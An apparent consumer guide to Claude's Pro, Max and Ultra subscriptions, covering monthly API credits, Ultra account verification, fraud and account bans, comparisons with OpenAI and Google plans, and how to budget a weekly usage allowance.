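Max has included $100 in monthly API credits, and Ultra $200, since 7 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. The credits don't benefit people who only use Claude's apps.

The next table combines that notice with Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. The Agent SDK is a toolkit for building programs that carry out tasks with Claude, and the `claude -p` command lets a script run a Claude Code task without a conversation.

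| The credits pay for | The credits do not pay for |
|---|---|
| The Claude API, including batches of requests | Interactive Claude Code in a terminal, code editor, desktop app or browser |
| The Playground, a page for testing Claude in the Claude Console (the website for API customers) | Use of the Claude apps beyond a plan's limits |
| Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents | Claude bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services |
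| The Agent SDK and `claude -p` with an API key from the linked account | The Agent SDK and `claude -p` while signed in with a Claude plan |

Subscribers have to claim the credits in the billing settings on Claude's website by linking a Console organisation (an API account). New subscribers can do this after seven days on the plan. Only Anthropic's support staff can change the link later. The credits don't require a payment card, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle.

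$100 buys 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million. It buys 200 million from the cheaper Haiku 5.5, according to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). Real projects get less because they also pay for input. Developers who can wait longer for results can send requests in batches at half price.

Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Claude API Guthaben für Max und Team* that the credits are worthwhile only for people who build on the API. That is right, and the credits are worth only as much as the API spending they replace. This table shows the combined monthly cost of a plan and API use, assuming the credits can pay for all of that use.

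| API use per month | Total with Pro | Total with Max | Total with Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| $50 | $70 | $100 | $200 |
| $80 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $150 | $170 | $150 | $200 |
| $200 | $220 | $200 | $200 |
| $300 | $320 | $300 | $300 |

A developer who already spends $80 a month on the API can move from Pro to Max at no extra cost. One who spends $200 or more pays the same total with Max or Ultra, so Ultra's larger allowance is free. This only works if they spend that much every month, because the credits don't roll over.

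Subscribers who run scripts with `claude -p` may also be able to save some of their weekly allowance by giving the script an API key from the linked account, so that the credits pay for that work. Giving the key only to the script keeps interactive Claude Code from using it too.

### Three users and their plans

These invented examples are based on the same assumption as the earlier calculations, that a week's allowance on Pro or Max equals eight full five-hour allowances, so one full five-hour allowance is 12.5% of the week's.

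A data analyst on Pro never uses more than 60% of her weekly allowance. But on Mondays and Thursdays, she starts at 9:00 with work that needs two five-hour allowances. She uses up the first at 11:00, waits until 14:00 for the second, and finishes at 16:00. On Max, the same work would use 40% of one five-hour allowance, and she would finish at 13:00.

Max would save her six hours of waiting a week, or about 26 a month, for another $80, which is roughly $3 an hour. If she can do something else while she waits, Pro is enough. Ultra would cost another $100 a month, and she would gain nothing because she wouldn't reach the five-hour limit on Max.

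A software developer on Max has a different problem. His weekly allowance resets on Monday morning and runs out by Wednesday evening. By the formula above, he needs about 8.3 Pro weekly allowances. Ultra gives him 10, so he would finish the week with about 17% left. The removal of the five-hour limit doesn't affect his decision, because his problem is the weekly total.

If he were on Pro and ran out on Wednesday, he would need only 1.7 Pro allowances. Max would cover that, but he would use just a third of it. He should compare the extra $80 with the price of usage credits for Thursday and Friday.

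The third user, an engineer on Max, starts a large job at 22:00 and wants the result by 6:00. The job uses 4% of her weekly allowance per hour. It reaches the five-hour limit shortly after 1:00, and if nothing restarts it, it will be only about 40% complete at 6:00. On a verified Ultra account, it would finish on time.

The weekly allowance also limits how many jobs she can run. Each night's job takes 32% of it on Max, so she can run three a week. On Ultra it takes 16%, so she can run six. If she needs a result every night, she should choose Ultra.

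Max would be enough for a lighter job, one that uses less than 2.5% of the weekly allowance per hour. At 2% per hour, for example, the job would use 10% of the allowance in five hours, without reaching the five-hour limit, and 80% over five nights.

She should also allow some time for verification before relying on Ultra for overnight work.

### Billing rules that affect the price

Yearly billing saves $40 on Pro, but it makes sense only for someone who expects to keep the plan for more than ten months. Monthly billing is a better start for someone who may soon need Max.

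A subscriber who moves from Max to Ultra on the web pays a prorated charge for the rest of the billing cycle, which is about $50 halfway through a month. If the subscriber has already claimed API credits, Anthropic also adds a prorated amount of credits immediately.

If a subscriber moves from yearly Pro to Max and the unused part of the Pro subscription is worth more than a month of Max, Anthropic credits the balance toward future subscription charges. A subscriber whose billing address has changed can't switch directly and has to cancel Pro and wait for it to end before buying Max.

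Subscribers who upgrade through Google Play pay the new plan's full price at once, so their first charge is larger than it would be on the web. The unused value of their old plan becomes extra days on the new one.

Anthropic doesn't normally refund the rest of a billing period when a subscriber cancels, according to Zenken's *Claude Pricing Guide*. It may refund an accidental purchase if the customer asks quickly. People who subscribed through an app store have to ask Apple or Google instead.

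### OpenAI's three Pro plans

OpenAI calls its largest individual ChatGPT plans Pro. Its $20 plan, Plus, is the nearest equivalent of Claude Pro. The allowances that matter most to heavy users are those for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks.

OpenAI has changed these allowances several times in recent months. On 29 September 2026 it launched a $500 plan and announced that it would halve the $200 plan's allowance, as Constantin reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (2026). The cut would have reduced that allowance from 20 times Plus's to 10 times, according to 金融界's *OpenAI上调ChatGPTPro等订阅额度，部分套餐翻倍并叫停200美元Pro降额计划* (2026).

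After a month of complaints, OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October and raised other allowances. Anthropic announced its own changes the next day. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Work and Codex allowance after 29 October | Ultrafast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro 100 | $100 | Doubled | No |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Doubled for subscribers who had the lower allowance, unchanged for the rest | No |
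| Pro 500 | $500 | Doubled | Yes |

McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, wrote that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three plans. This overstates the change to Pro 200. Existing subscribers with the higher allowance kept it, while the lower one applied to new customers who had missed a cut-off date in September, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

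Plus subscribers got no increase. OpenAI also did not raise the weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages in ordinary chat for Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers, as APPSO's *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (2026) noted.

Ultrafast mode is available only on Pro 500, the largest plan, and uses the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate. A subscriber who uses it for everything therefore runs out quickly. All three plans, like Max and Ultra, are sold only by the month.

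OpenAI appears to give heavy users a discount that Anthropic doesn't. Pro 200 provides 20 times Plus's allowance, so it costs $10 per Plus allowance, half the price of Plus. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the $100 plan's standard allowance as 5 times Plus's in May 2026. If that was still the standard in October, the doubling raised it to 10 times, and the $100 plan also cost $10 per Plus allowance.

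But these multiples may not hold over a whole week, which is also a weakness of the name Max 20x. In May, OpenAI listed 15 to 80 GPT-5.5 messages every five hours on Plus and 300 to 1,600 on the $200 plan, exactly 20 times as many. It said weekly limits might also apply but gave no multiple for them, so a buyer cannot assume that Pro 200 allows 20 times as much use as Plus over a week.

OpenAI's business plan is also worth considering for people who work in bursts. Companies with at least two employees can buy a Premium seat with no five-hour limit for $125 a month, or $100 a month with yearly billing. A Premium seat on Anthropic's Team plan has the same monthly price but keeps the five-hour limit. OpenAI doesn't promise to remove the limit from its individual Pro plans on the help page for those plans.

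### Google's AI Ultra

Google also calls its plan for heavy users Ultra. In spring 2026, some AI Ultra subscribers complained that their quotas seemed to have a weekly limit even though Google had advertised none.

Google has since made the quotas easier to see in Antigravity, its coding tool. One user calculated from the new display that the weekly quota equals three full five-hour quotas. If that also applies to AI Ultra, and the shorter quota refills after five hours, a subscriber could use up the weekly quota in a little over 10 hours. On Claude's Max plan, using up the weekly quota takes at least about 35 hours. A plan with frequent refills can still run out early in the week, so it's worth checking Google's weekly terms before buying.

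### Comparing allowances across companies

Claude's Ultra plan gives 10 times the weekly allowance of Pro, and ChatGPT's Pro 200 gives up to 20 times the allowance of Plus. These multiples can't be compared directly because the companies start from different amounts and count use differently. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its allowances, as 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026) pointed out, and neither has Anthropic.

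A buyer can make a rough comparison by subscribing to the two $20 plans, Claude Pro and ChatGPT Plus, for a month and giving them the same tasks. Suppose a typical task uses 4% of the weekly allowance on Claude Pro and 10% on ChatGPT Plus. Claude's Ultra plan would then cover 250 tasks a week, and ChatGPT's Pro 200 plan would cover 200 if its multiple of 20 applies to the weekly allowance. Other tasks could easily reverse the result.

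The test should include the time spent correcting poor results, since a task that has to run twice uses twice the allowance. As far as possible, it should also involve the models the buyer plans to use. Fable is difficult to test this way on Claude Pro because its use there doesn't appear in the weekly allowance.

Even a careful comparison of plans may become outdated. In November 2026 OpenAI told customers that it had been undercounting some requests to its GPT-6.2 models and had corrected the error. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that subscribers now reach their limits sooner at the same price and that OpenAI didn't tell them how much sooner. Anyone who tested ChatGPT before the correction should repeat the test before paying for a larger plan.

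## Getting an Ultra account verified

Anthropic verifies Ultra accounts automatically, so subscribers don't have to apply or submit documents. To guard against fraud and abuse, its system considers factors such as account history and past payments. 林 summarised these rules from Anthropic's help article *What is the Ultra plan?*, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) describes the check in the same way.

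Subscribers can see where they stand in Claude's settings:

1. Open Settings > Usage after buying Ultra. If there is a "Current session" bar, the temporary five-hour limit still applies.
2. Use Claude as normal and watch for an email from Anthropic about the removal of the limit.
3. Open the usage page again. The "Current session" bar should be gone, while the weekly limit still appears.

Anthropic gives no fixed waiting time and doesn't explain how it weighs the factors. A person who has paid for Pro or Max for several months has a longer record than someone who opens an account to buy Ultra, so upgrading an existing account is probably safer. Anthropic hasn't promised that it is faster.

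Anthropic didn't give the size of the temporary limit in its announcement. If it matches the old Max 20x limit, new subscribers have the same plan that Max 20x customers had before 30 October, with the same weekly allowance and interruptions.

### Three different checks

Anthropic also uses the word "verification" for a phone check and an identity check, which are easy to confuse with the one for Ultra.

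| | Ultra account check | Phone check | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to pass it | Ultra subscribers | New Claude users, and Ultra buyers at checkout | Some users |
| Purpose | To prevent fraud and abuse | To prevent spam and abuse | To prevent abuse, enforce Anthropic's rules and meet legal duties |
| Data | Account history, payment history and other factors | A phone number | A government photo ID and sometimes a selfie |
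| Who holds the data | Anthropic, in its existing records | Anthropic | Persona, an outside company, holds the images |
| Does passing it remove the five-hour limit? | Yes | No | Anthropic doesn't link the two |

According to 林, passing the phone check at checkout does not by itself remove the limit. This check causes the most confusion, because a buyer who has just typed in a code may reasonably think the account is now verified.

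Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* describes the check that new users complete when they sign up. Anthropic texts them a six-digit code and uses the number only for verification. It doesn't accept landlines or internet phone numbers, and it allows at most three accounts per number. Users can't change the number later, so a work number is a poor choice for a personal account.

The identity check requires much more. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for a government document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, they may now see the request when they open certain features or during routine checks. They need the original passport, driving licence or identity card, since Anthropic rejects scans, photocopies and digital licences. Some also have to take a live selfie with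 a phone.

Persona collects and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how Persona may use them and how long it keeps them. Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images to its own systems or use them to train its models.

### Why an account without a five-hour limit attracts fraud

Someone who steals an account, or gets one without paying, wants to use as much of it as possible before Anthropic notices, and the five-hour limit slows them down.

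The table shows the largest share of a week's allowance that a thief could use, starting from a full allowance. It uses the earlier example, in which the five-hour allowance on Max 20x was a quarter of the weekly one.

| Time until Anthropic blocks the account | With the Max 20x five-hour limit | With no five-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | Up to 100% |
| 6 hours | 50% | Up to 100% |
| 12 hours | 75% | Up to 100% |
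| 24 hours | 100% | 100% |

Using the whole week's allowance in an hour would require running many tasks at once, but a thief has no reason to hold back. The table also shows that the limit only helps if Anthropic catches the fraud within about 15 hours. By then, the thief will have used the full allowance even with the limit.

Payments can take much longer than that to fail. Some bank payments take at least six business days (eight calendar days) to confirm. An unpaid account that stayed open that long would pass a weekly reset and could use two weekly allowances. It therefore makes sense to check payment history, because a new unpaid account has no record of successful payments.

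The check is less useful against stolen logins, because a long-standing customer's account has a good record even when a thief is using it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) reports that thieves have used stolen logins to consume subscribers' allowances. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* points out that AI companies are attractive targets because they have quickly gained many paying customers and store their card details.

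### The unpaid subscriptions of July 2026

On Sunday 26 July 2026, people on Chinese forums and X began sharing a way to get Max 20x without paying, which worked because Anthropic activated subscriptions before receiving payment. *The Bug That Made Anthropic Close the Door on New Claude Signups* reconstructs the day from forum threads and screenshots, which showed active Max 20x plans and a charge of zero.

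Anthropic closed the gap within a day. Forum users reported losing their accounts within an hour of activation, long before any bank could have rejected a payment. The sudden burst of Max 20x purchases through an unusual payment route would have been easy to spot.

Two other claims spread widely on much weaker evidence. One was that Anthropic had lost a huge amount of money. 浮之静 (2026), in *没付钱先开会员？*, estimated on the same day that the loss might exceed ten million dollars, after seeing how far the instructions had spread and that some people had opened more than ten accounts each. At $200 a month, ten million dollars is the price of 50,000 subscriptions. But Anthropic's real loss was the computing these accounts used, and accounts that lasted an hour can't have used close to a month's worth.

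The other claim was that Anthropic had banned all new users and closed registration. People pointed to screenshots of a message about paused sign-ups, but Anthropic had been showing that message to some users since 2025. At least one forum thread from 26 July does describe new users who couldn't register, so Anthropic may have tightened its checks that day. The sign-up page was working normally two days later. Anthropic's status page listed no problem with sign-ups, and the company made no public statement.

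浮之静 predicted that the episode would lead to stricter checks and make subscribing harder. Three months later, Anthropic introduced a payment-history check for its $200 plan. It cited fraud and abuse in general, so a link to the July episode is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Sharing and reselling accounts

Sharing an account and reselling access both violate Anthropic's policies, according to *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. The five-hour limit made sharing inconvenient, because several people working at the same time could use up the allowance and then all have to wait. On a verified Ultra account, they can keep working until the week's allowance is gone.

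Friends who split an Ultra account save little, because a share equal to Pro's weekly allowance costs as much as a Pro plan. A reseller can still profit by selling more usage than the account has, or by selling access to an account someone else paid for.

Measures against such abuse can also affect people who pay for everything they use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that subscribers to the $200 plan complained in February 2026 of bans without warning, and that one accused Anthropic of "going after people with multiple paid Max accounts". Using a subscription through third-party software also appeared to put accounts at risk. Someone who needs more than Ultra provides is probably safer buying usage credits than a second subscription.

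### If the five-hour limit stays

A subscriber who still sees the "Current session" bar should first check that the account is on Ultra, since Max always has a five-hour limit. If it is, the usual remedy is to wait. Repeating the phone check won't help, and a new account would start without any history.

It's better to save usage credits for work that can't wait until the next reset, because subscribers pay extra for them while much of the weekly allowance may still be unused. They can also split a long job into parts that can resume after a pause, at no extra cost.

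If the limit is still there near the end of the first month, the subscriber can ask Anthropic's support team about it before the plan renews, and consider whether the plan is worth another $200 with the limit in place.

### If Anthropic suspends the account after payment

In May 2026, some new customers reported that Anthropic charged and banned them within the same minute, before they had sent a message. *Claude Is Banning Paid Accounts Within Seconds of Signup* suggests that an overcautious fraud filter was the cause and lists using a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) among the common triggers. The evidence comes from users' own reports, and Anthropic hadn't publicly explained the bans.

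Anthropic made a clearer mistake in April, when its automatic safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine fintech company. Belo's employees lost access to data and to processes they relied on, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026).

A suspended subscriber can fill in Anthropic's appeal form. It makes sense to keep the invoice and the suspension email, and to ask for a refund separately, because an appeal concerns account access. It is better to ask the bank to reverse the charge only as a last step, because Anthropic looks at payment history and a reversed payment could count against the account if the appeal succeeds.

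Figures from Anthropic (2026) give some idea of how likely an appeal is to succeed. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. The number of bans rose almost eightfold from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

The 42,000 reversals in six months, about 230 a day, equal less than 0.4% of the bans. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and some honest people probably gave up. But many of the banned accounts may have been fakes whose owners never intended to appeal. The figures also include free accounts, so they don't show how often Anthropic bans paying customers by mistake.

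### If a ban follows an identity check

An identity check can fail for harmless reasons, such as a blurry photo or an expired document. Anthropic allows several attempts, and users can try a different document. If all of them fail, users can contact Anthropic through a help form.

Anthropic may ban an account after the identity check if the user created it in an unsupported country, repeatedly broke the rules or is too young to use Claude, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

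In October 2026, holders of Russian passports complained that Anthropic had blocked them immediately after they uploaded their passports. One was a subscriber living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and Anthropic had charged him two days earlier. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) also describes cases in Georgia and Armenia, and a user whose appeal failed. Anthropic told the user in Georgia that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not say which rule he had broken.

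Anthropic's published policy restricts Claude by location and doesn't mention citizenship. Russia is not a supported country, and a Russian passport might make Anthropic suspect that its holder is there. But China isn't supported either, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check. Someone who opened an account in Russia before moving abroad could also have broken the location rule, which might explain some cases.

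Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted on 30 October that there was no independent evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Anthropic hadn't publicly addressed the complaints by then.

People in this position can appeal and include proof that they live in a supported country. They may also want to try exporting their chats straight away, since at least one blocked user could still do so. Anyone worried about the result of an identity request may want to save important work before completing the check. They could also use a local driving licence, since Anthropic accepts licences from most countries, though this may not affect the result.

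### Whether the wait is fair

The temporary limit is a mild precaution compared with a ban. Honest new customers keep their whole weekly allowance and can work from the first day, and many won't notice the limit.

People who bought Ultra for heavy work without interruptions pay the full $200 from the start, but they don't know when they will be able to work that way, and it may not be in the first month.

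Anthropic has good reason not to promise a date, because fraudsters could leave accounts idle until it passed. But it could publish how long most paying customers wait, without guaranteeing the same to everyone. It could also partly refund customers who pass the check only after their first month.

Until it does, a new customer with an urgent overnight job shouldn't buy Ultra expecting to run it that night. If Max can handle their work for now, they can start there for $100, build up a payment record and move to Ultra later.

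## Planning a week's work on Ultra and what to do when the allowance runs out

Verified Ultra accounts have no five-hour limit to spread the work out, so their holders have to pace their own use of the weekly allowance. How long it lasts depends on which Claude model they use and how much text it reads and writes.

### What uses up the allowance

The table combines advice from Anthropic's article on usage and length limits with tips from Anthropic's article on usage credits.

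| What increases use | Why | How to use less |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | The same work takes more of the allowance | Use Haiku or Sonnet for routine tasks |
| A higher effort level (how thoroughly Claude works) | Claude uses more tokens on reasoning and checking | Lower it when a quick answer is enough |
| A long conversation | Claude reads the earlier messages again | Start a new conversation for each new topic |
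| Large files | They stay in the conversation and add to what Claude rereads | Keep them in a project, where Claude can load only the relevant parts |
| Connected tools and web search | Their instructions and results add text | Turn off the ones a task doesn't need |
| Several agents at once | Each one reads and writes its own text | Run fewer at a time |

API prices give a rough idea of how much the choice of model affects the allowance. For the same amount of writing, Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 and 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5. If the plan limits follow those prices, Fable uses up the allowance about twice as fast as Opus.

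Some newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, always reason before they answer. Subscribers can't turn this off, but a lower effort level reduces it. Work that is easy to check is the best place to first try a setting that uses less of the allowance.

### Why long conversations use more

A language model doesn't remember earlier messages by itself, so the app sends Claude the conversation so far with each new message.

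Suppose each message and its reply add 5,000 tokens to a conversation. Claude reads about 5,000 tokens for the first message and 100,000 for the twentieth. Over all 20 messages it reads 1.05 million tokens, although the conversation contains only 100,000.

Caching makes this much cheaper. Anthropic's computers keep the processed text for a short time, so Claude doesn't have to process it again for the next message. On the API, reading cached text normally costs a tenth of the usual input price, while saving new text to the cache costs 25% more than usual. Cached text also seems to count much less toward subscription limits.

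The next table uses those API rates. The last column gives the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same as the total.

| | Tokens read | Equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 20 messages | 1,050,000 | 220,000 |
| Two conversations of 10 messages | 550,000 | 170,000 |

Splitting the conversation would save almost half without caching, but with caching it saves less than a quarter. That saving disappears if the user has to explain the background again. It makes sense to start a new conversation when the topic changes, but not in the middle of a task.

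The cache doesn't last long, so if someone returns to a 100,000-token conversation after a long lunch, their next message may use allowance for all of it again. Switching models has the same effect because each model has its own cache. Before a long break, the user can ask Claude for a short summary and start a new conversation from that.

In Claude Code, a single instruction can lead to dozens of steps, such as opening a file or running a test. Claude rereads the conversation at each step, so one short request can use more of the allowance than an afternoon of chat. Agents working in parallel multiply this usage, and several of them may read the same files.

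When a conversation nears the model's length limit, Claude can summarise the older messages and continue. Summarising uses some of the allowance, so Anthropic suggests starting a new chat instead if the usage limit is near.

### Budgeting the week

Subscribers can budget in percentages of the weekly allowance:

1. Open Settings > Usage, and note the weekly percentage and the time of the next reset. In Claude Code's terminal version, the `/usage` command shows the limits too.
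2. Run a few typical tasks with nothing else going on, then check the percentage again.
3. Divide the increase by the number of tasks to get the cost of one.
4. Divide the remaining percentage by that cost.

If four reports raise the weekly bar from 22% to 34%, each one uses about 3% of the allowance. The remaining 66% is enough for about 22 more, but it's better to plan for about 18 in case a report takes longer than usual. A single short task may hardly move the bar, so measuring several gives a better estimate.

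The same method works for long jobs. Suppose a programmer has a job that uses 3% of her weekly allowance per hour, and she wants to run it for eight hours a day from Monday to Friday. She needs 120%:

3% × 8 hours × 5 days = 120%

If her limit resets just before she starts on Monday, she will have used 96% of it by Thursday evening. On Friday the job will stop after 1 hour and 20 minutes, leaving 6 hours and 40 minutes of work undone. To make the allowance last through Friday, she can run the job for 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, or cut its use to 2.5% per hour with a lower effort level or a smaller model.

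A different reset day wouldn't solve the problem, because there are five working days between any two resets. If her limit reset on Thursday mornings, she would run out on Wednesday instead. But a midweek reset would help with a single busy week. She could use 72% of one allowance from Monday to Wednesday and 48% of the next on Thursday and Friday, as long as she had used no more than 28% of the first before Monday.

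Running several copies of the job brings the end of the allowance much closer.

| Jobs at once | Weekly allowance used per hour | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 2 | 6% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 3 | 9% | About 11 hours |

Three jobs run by parallel agents from 9:00 on Monday would use up the week's allowance by about 20:00 that evening. That may be fine if all the work is done by then, but it is a problem if the subscriber still needs Claude on Tuesday.

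Vonk schedules heavy work right after the weekly reset, when the full allowance is available for an agent that may spend two hours on a codebase. This is a good habit for jobs that mustn't stop halfway. Optional work, such as tidying old code, fits better in the last hours before a reset, because any allowance unused at the reset is lost.

### When the Fable limit runs out first

Someone who uses only Fable reaches the Fable limit when the weekly bar is at 50%.

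Suppose the programmer's job uses 3% of the weekly allowance per hour with Opus 5.5 and 6% with Fable 5.2, in line with their output prices.

| How she uses the week | Hours with Fable | Hours with Opus | Limit that stops her first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Opus | 0 | 33⅓ | Weekly |
| Only Fable | 8⅓ | 0 | Fable |
| Fable until its limit, then Opus | 8⅓ | 16⅔ | Fable |
| Opus for 70% of the allowance, then Fable | 5 | 23⅓ | Weekly |

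On a verified Ultra account, she could spend her whole Fable limit in one long working day.

In the last row, she has used 70% of her weekly allowance on Opus, so she has only 30% left for anything, including Fable. The Fable limit doesn't set any of the allowance aside, so if she needs Fable for a difficult task on Friday, she has to save enough for it. In this example, an hour of Fable every day uses 30% of the weekly allowance.

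### What published usage logs add

Few published records help with this kind of planning. Dobrushskiy's measurements compare the two limits on one account, but they don't show how much work another subscriber could do in a week.

Maborak Technologies, a Canadian technology team, analysed one subscriber's Claude Code log from October 2026. According to 林, the team used the log to discuss how heavy use can fall into a few working periods. 林 cautioned that the log can't show how long other Ultra accounts could work without a break.

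If other people work in the same uneven way, a daily average is a poor guide, and it helps to check the usage page more often on the busiest days. But the log reflects one person's projects, models and habits, and almost all of the October records date from before Anthropic lifted the five-hour limit. Subscribers will learn more from a few days of their own figures.

### Choosing what to do at a limit

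The first step is to find out which limit stopped the work. Claude Code's message shows the limit and its reset time, according to Inventive HQ's *Claude Limit Reset*. The usage page shows the same information after the message is closed.

The cheapest options come first:

1. If only the Fable limit has run out, switch to another model. The rest of the weekly allowance is still available at no extra cost.
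2. If the account has a limit reset, consider using it.
3. If the work can wait, wait for the weekly reset.
4. If it can't, pay for usage credits.

Ultra is the largest individual plan, so upgrading isn't an option. Developers whose work can run through the API may be able to use their monthly API credits first.

### Using a limit reset

Many subscribers received Fable limit resets when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, the German version of Anthropic's help article, the number of resets depends on how long ago the subscriber's first paid invoice was, even if they later cancelled and came back.

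| Time since first paid invoice | Fable limit resets on Max or Ultra |
|---|---|
| Less than six months | 1 |
| Six to 12 months | 2 |
| More than 12 months | 3 |

An account has limit resets only if its paid billing started before 10:00 Pacific time on the launch day, so someone who first subscribed in December has none. Resets on Max and Ultra expire at 23:59 Pacific time on 8 March 2027, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable Limit Reset* (2026). Subscribers can see their resets in Settings > Usage.

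A Fable limit reset restores only the part of the weekly allowance used on Fable. It also completely refills the five-hour allowance on accounts that have one. The first row of this table is Anthropic's example, and Digital Matters calculated the others.

| Used on Fable | Used on other models | Weekly use before the reset | Weekly use after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
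| 20% | 70% | 90% | 70% |

The best time to use a reset is when Fable use has reached 50% and the next weekly reset is still several days away. On Ultra, this restores the equivalent of five Pro weekly allowances, worth about $23 at the plan's normal price. Using it the evening before the weekly reset would waste most of it.

A subscriber can use a reset before reaching any limit but can't undo this. Anyone who cancels or moves to a smaller plan loses any unused resets, so an Ultra subscriber thinking of switching to Max should use them first.

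### Waiting for the next week

Waiting is free and often the right choice when the allowance runs out a day or two early. The subscriber can use the time to review Claude's work so far or prepare instructions for the next job.

The wait is sometimes shorter than expected, because Anthropic and OpenAI occasionally refill all users' weekly allowances, often to make up for technical problems. Woolf (2026), in *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*, counted six such refills for OpenAI's Codex in two weeks of July 2026.

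Woolf complained that the companies generally don't announce these refills through their own channels. A full refill is worth about $25 on a $100 plan to someone who uses all of it, but almost nothing if it comes a few hours before their regular reset. It's worth checking the usage page for a refill before buying credits, but refills are too unpredictable to plan a week around.

### Turning on usage credits

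Subscribers have to turn on usage credits on Claude's website, even if they bought their plan through a phone's app store. Anthropic gives these steps:

1. Open Settings > Usage and find the "Usage credits" section.
2. Click "Enable" and add a payment method if there isn't one.
3. Click "Adjust limit" and set a monthly spending limit.
4. Click "Add funds", enter an amount and click "Purchase".
5. Decide whether to turn on auto-reload, which buys more credits automatically when the balance gets low.

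Claude then continues past a limit without asking each time, and a notification changes to "Now using credits". Work on credits stops when the subscriber reaches the spending limit, or when the balance runs out and auto-reload is off. The spending limit matters for overnight jobs because nobody is there to see the notification.

With credits on, subscribers who keep working in Fable start paying extra as soon as they reach the Fable limit, even if half of their weekly allowance is left. Switching to Opus at that point would cost nothing extra. People who would rather choose for themselves whether to switch or pay can leave credits off until they need them.

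In most countries, credits don't expire. In Japan, credits bought since 10 September 2026 expire after six months.

### Discounted bundles

Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* describes a cheaper way to buy credits in advance.

| Value of the credits | Discount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | $45 |
| $250 | 20% | $200 |
| $1,000 | 30% | $700 |

Individual subscribers can buy bundles worth up to $2,000 a month. After turning on usage credits, they click "Buy usage" on the usage page and choose a size. Anthropic offered the bundles on Pro, Max and Team before the renaming, when Max still included the $200 plan. Ultra subscribers should be able to buy them too, but it's sensible to check that the discount appears at checkout.

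The $250 bundle is worth buying only if you expect to spend more than $200 on credits. The largest bundle suits people who regularly exceed their allowance, but $700 is a lot to pay in advance for a single week's overrun, even if the rest of the balance stays available.

### What one day's overrun costs

The programmer with the 3% job still had six hours and 40 minutes of work left on Friday. The price of that work depends on how many tokens it uses, which varies greatly between light and heavy work.

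The table shows what it would cost to use Fable 5.2 for the hours after the allowance runs out, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Cached text costs $0.80 per million tokens if the usual discount applies. The light session comes from Anthropic's price example, and the heavy job is hypothetical.

| | Light coding session | Heavy job with several agents |
|---|---|---|
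| New text read per hour | 50,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Text read from the cache per hour | None | 20 million tokens |
| Text written per hour | 15,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
| Cost per hour | $1 | $42 |
| Cost of 6 hours 40 minutes | About $7 | $280 |

Each hour of the heavy job costs $10 for new text (including the charge for saving it in the cache), $16 for cached text and $16 for output. Finishing Friday's work this way would cost more than a month of Ultra. A $250 bundle plus $30 of ordinary credits would lower the price to $230.

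The same tokens would cost $175 at Opus 5's lower rates. Older estimates for Fable may be too high, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens.

A job that uses 3% of an Ultra allowance an hour is probably closer to the heavy example than to the light one. The safest way to find out is to set a low spending limit, run the job on credits for 15 minutes and multiply the charge by four. If the result is near $42 an hour, most people should leave the work until the reset.

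### A week's allowance gone on the first day

On a verified account, the weekly bar is the only warning that someone is using the allowance too quickly. A person who works five days a week can use about 20% a day. If the bar rises by 9% in the first hour, as it does with the three parallel jobs, continuing at that rate will use up the week's allowance by that evening.

Pausing some of the agents is a good first response to high usage, because their finished work remains and they can continue later. The subscriber can then look for the cause, which may be a high effort level, a very long conversation or several agents doing the same research. Fixing these problems after the allowance has run out doesn't restore any of it.

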